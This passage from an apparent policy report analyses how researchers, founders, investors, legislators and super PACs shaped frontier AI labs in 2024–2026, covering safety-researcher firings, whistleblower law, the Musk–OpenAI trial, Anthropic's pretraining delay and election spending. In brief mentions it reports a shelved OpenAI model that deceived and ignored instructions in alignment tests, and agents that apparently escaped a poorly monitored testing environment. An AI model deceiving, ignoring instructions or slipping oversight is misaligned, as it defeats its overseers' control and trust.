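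Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and the company's reply. OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, it praised the three researchers' work and told staff that it never dismisses people for raising concerns. It would not say which policies the researchers had broken. In a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

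More details came out later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

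There are reasonable arguments for both accounts. Disappearing messages look bad in a leak investigation, but privacy-minded people often use them. OpenAI was also unusually nervous about security because police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. And it doesn't seem to have dismissed the many other employees who signed the July letter or criticised Brockman's donation, which it might have done if it simply wanted to punish dissent. On the other side, a company with a clear case could more easily name the rule each person broke. No outside body has published a review that would settle the question.

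The reasons for two earlier dismissals at OpenAI are similarly uncertain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with Sutskever and Leike, lost his job in 2024, reportedly for leaking (Fortune, 2024). In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. It accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

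Even if every dismissal was justified, OpenAI's other employees can't tell what would get them fired, so cautious people will do less than the rules allow. The three researchers said this was already happening, and that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal a week earlier. They had an interest in saying so, but it's a likely result when a company dismisses people abruptly and doesn't explain why. Safety researchers may be especially exposed, since their work often requires them to talk to outside experts about unreleased systems.

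The dismissals brought the researchers some outside help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wanted him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their party was in the minority, so they could embarrass OpenAI but had little power to compel an answer.

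OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included placing outside safety auditors inside the company. If the company follows through, the researchers may get much of what they asked for without being there to see whether it's done well.

### What whistleblower law protects

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details of their concerns, though the agreements may have kept them from saying more.

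California has since addressed part of the problem with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it overrides contracts that would prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

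SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside it. It also protects them only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, journalists or the public. The three researchers would get little help from the law for their conversations with METR or Greenblatt, whatever those contained. They might have a better case if they had raised the same dangers with their managers first and could link those complaints to their dismissal.

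California's older employment law protects a wider group of workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, such as training a more capable model sooner than a cautious person would. Both laws make it somewhat safer for an employee to report a danger, but neither requires anyone to agree with the report or delay a model because of it.

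### Which demands succeeded

Staff did best when they asked for a small concession that one person could grant. Google gave up a small contract, Brockman kept his own money, and OpenAI stopped enforcing terms that had become a scandal. The exception is the 2023 letter. Staff got what they asked for on a very large question, but most of the company signed the letter and the richest investor wanted the same thing. In these cases, no protest by researchers alone made a lab give up a leading model or a large part of its revenue. The yielding condition predicts roughly this pattern, since a lab can make many small concessions to keep scarce people content.

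The concessions also had more to do with politics, contracts and personnel than with how the labs build AI. Employees doing ordinary safety testing may have affected a release more than any open letter had. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model in September 2026 because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. But a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so the company had a commercial reason to listen to its testers.

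### The failures that nobody reports

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. After the breach and other incidents, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The incidents therefore led OpenAI to change much more than the two employees' warning had.

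Outsiders know about this warning only because the danger it described came true. If the agents had stayed in their testing environment, the two employees would have been just as right about the monitoring, but reporters probably wouldn't have written about them. Managers may have turned down hundreds of similar requests that everyone has since forgotten.

Selective press coverage makes employee pressure look more effective than it is. Suppose that employees succeed in one attempt out of ten, and that the press reports 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, the public would hear about eight successes and nine failures, and would conclude that employees win nearly half the time. These figures are made up, but the press does have reason to favour successes, since a cancelled donation is more newsworthy than one that goes ahead despite some complaints on Slack.

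Case reports also miss small successes, which biases them in the other direction. A manager who improves a safety test after a good argument in a meeting has no reason to tell a journalist, and the researcher who made the argument may prefer to let the manager take the credit. Together, these successes could account for most of researchers' influence. The missing failures probably matter more for large demands, because a lab can hide a refused request to delay a major model much more easily than an actual delay.

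Better records would help show how often employees' warnings succeed. SB 53 requires large labs to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports and the labs' responses with their directors every quarter. Each lab's directors could therefore begin to work this out, at least for the most serious risks, but the law doesn't require them to publish what they find.

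## Case reports: founders, executives and owners

Employees who press their company need someone above them to concede. At the five leading labs, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Alexandr Wang run the AI work. All five founded a company, and none joined a lab as an employee and rose to the top. Each still has less control over the course of AI than his job title suggests.

### How the five got there

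Altman was a founder and investor rather than a scientist. When he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he was running Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019.

Amodei's career comes closest to the one an ambitious researcher might imagine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. According to a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he worked at Google Brain, then became OpenAI's vice-president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. Promotion gave him a large say in OpenAI's research but not control of the company. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues.

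Musk was OpenAI's co-chair and its biggest early donor. He left in 2018. By the time he founded xAI in 2023, Tesla and SpaceX had made him the richest person in the world.

Hassabis designed video games and took a doctorate in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023, putting Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. In 2016 Wang left university to found Scale AI, which supplied labelled data that AI companies used to train their models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang to lead its AI work.

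| Person | Position before | Decisive step | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Head of Y Combinator | Co-founded OpenAI, 2015 | Founding |
| Amodei | Vice-president of research at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic, 2021 | Leaving to found |
| Hassabis | Game designer and neuroscientist | Sold DeepMind to Google, 2014 | Founding, then being bought |
| Musk | Co-chair of OpenAI until 2018 | Founded xAI, 2023 | Leaving to found, after five years |
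| Wang | Head of Scale AI | Sold 49% of Scale to Meta, 2025 | Being bought |

Some lab employees have risen through promotion to the level just below chief executive. Jakub Pachocki joined OpenAI as a researcher in 2017 and became chief scientist in 2024. Mira Murati joined in 2018, became chief technology officer, and served as interim chief executive for one weekend in November 2023.

Big technology companies have promoted employees to chief executive. Sundar Pichai joined Google as a product manager in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015. Satya Nadella became Microsoft's chief executive after 22 years at the company. Both men gained great power over a lab's money and computers, but they started long before anyone would have joined either company to influence AGI.

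We can't estimate the odds from five successes without a list of everyone who tried. Founders who fall behind sometimes get a senior job anyway. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, along with most of the staff of his start-up Inflection, and put him in charge of its consumer AI. That year Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to found Character.AI. Starting a company may therefore be a faster way into a large lab's management than working there, at least for people the lab already wants.

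Founding a lab that competes at the frontier has become much more expensive. In July 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk he had reason to believe AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, though part of this went on serving customers. Someone starting now would probably do better to build something the labs need, as Wang did.

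### What the founders wrote about control

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. The case made many of the founders' private emails public. These emails are better evidence of motive than interviews, because the founders wrote them to one another years before the lawsuit. But they are incomplete, and OpenAI (2024) published a selection to support its side. It helps to read that selection alongside *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which puts the emails released by the company and the court in one sequence.

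Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. A month later he proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk agreed to the whole proposal, under which five people would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

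Much of the anxiety among OpenAI's founders was about DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was a rival's opinion of Hassabis, so it is better evidence of why Musk funded OpenAI than of what Hassabis planned.

The founders faced the same question about themselves in 2017, when they decided that OpenAI needed billions of dollars and therefore a business that could attract investors. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told him in August that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They would have accepted his control for the first two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage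 them to start their own company.

His offer in September was milder than OpenAI's summary suggests. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. He would appoint four members of a 16-person board, giving him a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, they should probably lose.

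Brockman and Sutskever didn't trust the promise. In the email that warned of an "AGI dictatorship", they pointed out that Musk had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected him to keep control once the company got close to AGI, whatever he intended at the time. At the trial, Altman testified that Musk had claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract that said so.

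Altman also told the jury that the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. He recalled Musk answering that it should perhaps pass to Musk's children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This testimony deserves less weight than the emails because Altman gave it nine years after the conversation, while defending himself against Musk.

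In the same 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

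All of them seem to have sincerely feared that one person would control AGI, but their plans for preventing it usually included a role for themselves. Altman put himself among the five trustees, and Musk wanted to begin with full control. Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire. That offer is the best evidence in these emails that anyone cared more about the outcome than about their own position. But they made it because they were desperate to keep Musk, and nobody accepted.

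In the email, Brockman and Sutskever disagreed with Musk about a source of leverage that every employee has, the ability to leave. Musk had told them it was their greatest power. They replied that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual. Musk was right about the company's stage in 2023, when the staff's threat to leave defeated the board. His co-founders were thinking of a later stage, when a lab might no longer need the people who built it.

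### The verdict, and what Musk's money bought

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's conversion into a business and award tens of billions of dollars in damages. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury of nine took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity.

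The Free Press Journal reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer (Fortune, 2026).

Musk's case is a warning to anyone who hopes to gain influence by donating to a lab. He had pledged up to $1 billion to OpenAI and gave about $38 million. He had great leverage while OpenAI needed his next payment, and in September 2017 he used it by withholding funds until the others promised to stay. Once OpenAI found other money, his past donations gave him no vote. OpenAI says it later offered him shares several times and he declined. In 2025 he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of the company, roughly 2,500 times what he had given, and OpenAI turned it down.

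### When formal control fails

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Sutskever, who worked closely with him, had given it serious reasons to do so. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for about a year. He confirmed that he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Helen Toner, then a director, said the board acted on a pattern of behaviour that included resisting its oversight.

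The board still lost within five days. It had told the staff and the public very little, and Altman testified that it told him hardly more, according to Quartz (2026). It also had no successor the staff would accept. Murati, its first choice, later testified that Altman had undermined her and hadn't always told the truth, yet she too signed the employees' letter demanding his return. Sutskever testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed.

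Some of the signers therefore had grave doubts about Altman but thought his return was better than a mass departure of staff. A board can formally dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, but to make the dismissal last, this board would have needed a credible replacement, reasons it was willing to publish, and some assurance from Microsoft. Directors can arrange these in advance, so the episode doesn't prove that a board can never remove a popular founder.

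DeepMind's founders had scarce skills and the respect of their staff, but they had sold the company. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but never disclosed the board's members. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring.

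DeepMind's dependence on Google helps explain why. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever passed on a rumour that large Google Brain experiments used up the computing quotas of everyone at DeepMind. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at around $250 million, excluding computing, and noted that Alphabet could easily afford this even if DeepMind earned nothing. Few other owners could have afforded it. Hassabis and his colleagues could have resigned, but they would have left behind the computers, the code and most of the money.

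Two years after Hassabis lost the argument about DeepMind's independence, Google put him in charge of its combined AI research, with far more staff and computing power than DeepMind had on its own. That influence is much more useful to someone who wants to direct research than to someone who wants to stop one company from controlling AGI, because Google still owns the result.

### What Amodei's delay bought

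Amodei has a stronger position than Hassabis because he and his co-founders hold most of the votes on general questions. In September 2026 he used that position to call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab with the same access as an employee, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

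On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and better alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

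Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep finding better training methods while they wait and then use them in the postponed run.

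Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes a new frontier model, it won't use that model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days. A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

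| Measure | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence 126 days later |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later |

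The two sets of figures come from the same AI Futures Project model, so their agreement doesn't confirm either set. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period achieves less than one might expect because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and it favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

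The model measures the delay in days but doesn't account for how Anthropic uses the time. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing its AI model, or six weeks of alignment work fixes a dangerous fault, the delay will have been worth far more than two days. How Anthropic uses the time is what matters by the test of direction rather than speed, and outsiders can't yet judge it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, a change that could outlast the delay.

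### Whether other labs follow

Amodei has always justified running a frontier lab by its effect on other labs, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

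This is a plausible use of the scarcity of researchers, and it gives a chief executive influence over labs he doesn't control, but the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic. He also objects to the larger strategy, because a lab that leads in order to pull others towards safety also pulls them towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if its own safety standards are too low. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind.

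*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's September essay. The voluntary agreement that the labs signed with President Trump later that month recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. By then the July letter and the Hugging Face breach had pushed everyone in the same direction, so Amodei doesn't deserve all the credit. But a chief executive can offer to go first, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss than the same proposal from an employee.

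Karpf argues that Amodei shouldn't have this much power over the question. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in asking everyone to slow down, since that could help it stay ahead. The later delay is some evidence against this motive, because it slowed only Anthropic.

### The model OpenAI shelved

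OpenAI went further in that it cancelled the October release of a model it had already trained, GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* reported problems with deception as well as with following instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

It's hard to say how much of this was Altman's doing, since testers found the faults and the safety committee can stop a release without him. The decision did change what the public got, which a pause alone would not have done. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since it went only weeks without a new model before releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A lab that expects a better version soon loses little by holding the current one to high standards. Nobody has yet seen what OpenAI would do if the successor failed too and a rival was pulling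 ahead.

### What competitors and investors permit

It seems a leading lab could bear a six-week delay. Anthropic's sales are about $90 million a day. If a new model raised them by a tenth, the delay would cost roughly $380 million, or about four days' revenue. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there, and it would grow with each further month of delay.

Investors didn't punish the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have thought the delay trivial or expected the laws Amodei proposed to burden his competitors more than Anthropic. The founders' votes also meant that shareholders could hardly have stopped him.

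Musk is even safer from his shareholders because he holds more than four-fifths of SpaceX's votes. He needed only 42.5% of the equity to get them under the structure SpaceX planned for its listing, according to a Reuters report cited in ppb1701's *Disappearing Emails*. He could slow SpaceX's AI work for a year, and the other owners could only complain or sell.

Board votes matter less when a lab depends on someone else's money. Microsoft has never controlled OpenAI's board, but it paid for much of the computing. In a 2022 email shown at the trial, Nadella complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the following year, and wrote that spending so much without "control of destiny" made no sense. He wanted a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how. Musk's lawyers argued that Nadella had pushed OpenAI towards revenue, citing later messages in which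 he urged Altman to start charging for ChatGPT soon (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Altman may well have wanted the revenue anyway. Still, a chief executive who has to raise billions every year can't plan a long delay without asking the funders.

A profitable company with secure founders has more freedom, but competition still limits how it can use that freedom. If Anthropic stopped for a year, the other four labs could catch up within months, and Amodei would lose the lead that gives him much of his influence. The labs could slow down together, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) hoped, but Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Even he therefore needs politicians' help to get a delay long enough to matter by his own standard.

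## Case reports: politicians, officials and political donors

Dario Amodei can delay Anthropic's models, but only a government can force his competitors to delay theirs. Two state legislators, Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, have come closest to giving the American labs orders. Each wrote a safety law for frontier AI, gave up its strictest parts before a governor would sign it, and then ran for Congress. AI companies' executives, investors and employees helped spend tens of millions of dollars to influence which politicians would write the next laws, but achieved much less.

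### Scott Wiener and California's law

Wiener, a lawyer, had held elected office for 13 years, first in San Francisco's city government and then in the state senate, when he introduced a bill called SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire outside auditors, be able to shut the models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

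OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed the bill, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That August, Wiener removed from the bill a proposed state agency for frontier AI and much of the attorney general's power to sue a careless lab before anyone got hurt, partly to meet objections from Anthropic. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It has no shutdown requirement and no ban on dangerous releases. One draft required outside audits, but Wiener removed them. Besides protecting some whistleblowers, the law requires the largest labs to:

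- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger

Most of the leading labs had already published such plans voluntarily, so the law mainly stops them from quietly dropping or ignoring their plans. A lab can still weaken its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but that is only about 16 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

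New India Abroad quotes Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals for Congress, accusing him of working with the AI lobby "to water down AI regulations in California". Wiener did accept much weaker terms in SB 53, but Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, so the alternative was probably no law.

### Alex Bores and New York's law

Bores had worked as a data scientist at Palantir and knew more about software than most legislators. He joined the state assembly in January 2023. In March 2025 he introduced the RAISE Act, which Andrew Gounardes sponsored in the state senate, and the legislature passed it that June. The bill would have barred labs from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

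Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to look more like California's law. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a tighter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and its financial regulator gained an office to oversee the labs. The law takes effect in January 2027.

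The governor was the main obstacle in both states. Someone advising Newsom or Hochul may have had as much influence over the final text as the legislator who wrote the bill, without becoming known for it. But neither governor would have had a bill to weaken if Wiener and Bores hadn't got one through the legislature.

### How their campaigns for Congress ended

Wiener ran for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker, will leave in January. In November he beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). In *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, Zhou and Gilman (2026) found at least $18 million in spending on his side and $5 million on hers.

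The Information reports that he had support from Public First, a network of super PACs that wants stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. But he was a well-known politician with a head start, so AI money is unlikely to have decided the race.

Wiener will move from a 40-seat state senate to the 435-seat House, where as a new member he may at first have less influence over AI than he had in California. But he could speak with unusual authority against any bill to override state AI laws, and his party will control Congress.

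Bores lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Sledge (2026) analyzed federal election records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for and against him. Stan (2026) gives slightly higher figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reporting that Leading the Future, the network that Greg Brockman helped to fund, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him.

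Bores therefore lost even though more AI money was spent supporting him than opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had once worked for the retiring congressman, which may have mattered more than either network's advertisements. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he campaigned on AI safety.

The influence of money on a race depends on how much it shifts the odds and how differently the candidates would behave in office. Suppose the attacks cut Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and Lasher will vote as Bores would have on nine out of ten AI questions. Leading the Future would then have had a 2% chance of changing one House member's vote on any given AI question. This figure leaves out that Bores might have had more influence than Lasher by writing bills and persuading colleagues.

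The network may have cared more about frightening other politicians. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter legislators from trying to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2026). It may have deterred some who never said so. But the attacks also made Bores nationally known, and two other legislators who had written AI bills, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Wiener, won seats in Congress in November.

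### What the super PACs bought

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Sledge describes its model, Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge fund to reward friendly politicians and punish hostile ones. Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

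The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, 42% of it on Bores's race. They then became much more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are sure to win anyway. Fairshake boasted of a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in November, so its overall win rate would be just as misleading.

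Individual races are more informative. The table combines results from Stan, The Information, White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and The Texas Tribune (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Texas House seat, Republican primary | Leading the Future, about $372,000 for Chris Gober | Gober won the nomination |
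| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout won the nomination, then lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Rutinel |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques won the nomination, then lost |
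| California 11th District | Public First, for Wiener | Wiener won |

Public First did better than its rival in these races, but the list is short, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost. Graham and Buckhout might have lost whichever donor supported them, and Rutinel and Wiener might have won without any donor's help.

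Money probably works best in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Even the crypto groups, which lost most of their biggest bets in November, put $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries behind winners. But open support from AI donors can now hurt a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) describes a poll in three states in which about three-quarters of likely voters said an AI super PAC's support would put them off a candidate. The Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, paid for the poll, so the true figure may be lower.

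Leading the Future's influence comes mainly from fear, since any politician might face an $8 million campaign even though most never will. Losing expensive races makes that threat less believable. Stan reports that the network ended the season with just over $20 million, and that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, the network still wanted its national rulebook.

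Opponents of data centres won far more on the same day. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, by Stan's count. Companies can often build somewhere else, so these votes may only slow the industry down. But the votes were binding, and their organisers didn't need to elect a sympathetic politician and hope he kept his word.

### Donations from lab employees

Lab employees can also give directly to candidates. Federal law limits each person to $3,500 per candidate per election, or $7,000 for a primary and general election together. Candidates control this money, unlike money a super PAC spends on their behalf, and can buy television time with it at lower rates than super PACs pay.

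By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, so there were about 70 of them. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000. Many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety.

Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff worked against the company's president, giving hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. At Anthropic, employees and executives gave to the same side, and Amodei gave Public First $1 million.

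Wiener's supporters spent $18 million, more than 2,000 times the maximum gift of $7,000. A gift of that size may still get a donor a conversation with a candidate, particularly early in a campaign, and a researcher who can explain how models work might use it well. Employees as a group could soon matter much more. One early Anthropic employee with $100 million in shares could pay for everything Public First spent on Bores and have most of the money left. But Bores lost, so someone planning to get rich at a lab and then buy political influence should expect a poor return from expensive elections.

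### David Sacks and the White House

Appointed officials can gain power much faster than legislators. David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, helped raise money for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. That December, Trump chose him as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks didn't need to win an election or Senate confirmation, and he had never run a frontier lab.

He helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favoured rapid construction and fewer rules. He also pushed for the federal government to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and other agencies to use federal funding to put pressure on states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week.

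It's hard to separate Sacks's influence from what Trump would have done without him. Before Trump hired Sacks, the Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. Sacks probably mattered more on the details, such as how hard the administration fought state AI laws. Even there he needed Congress, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

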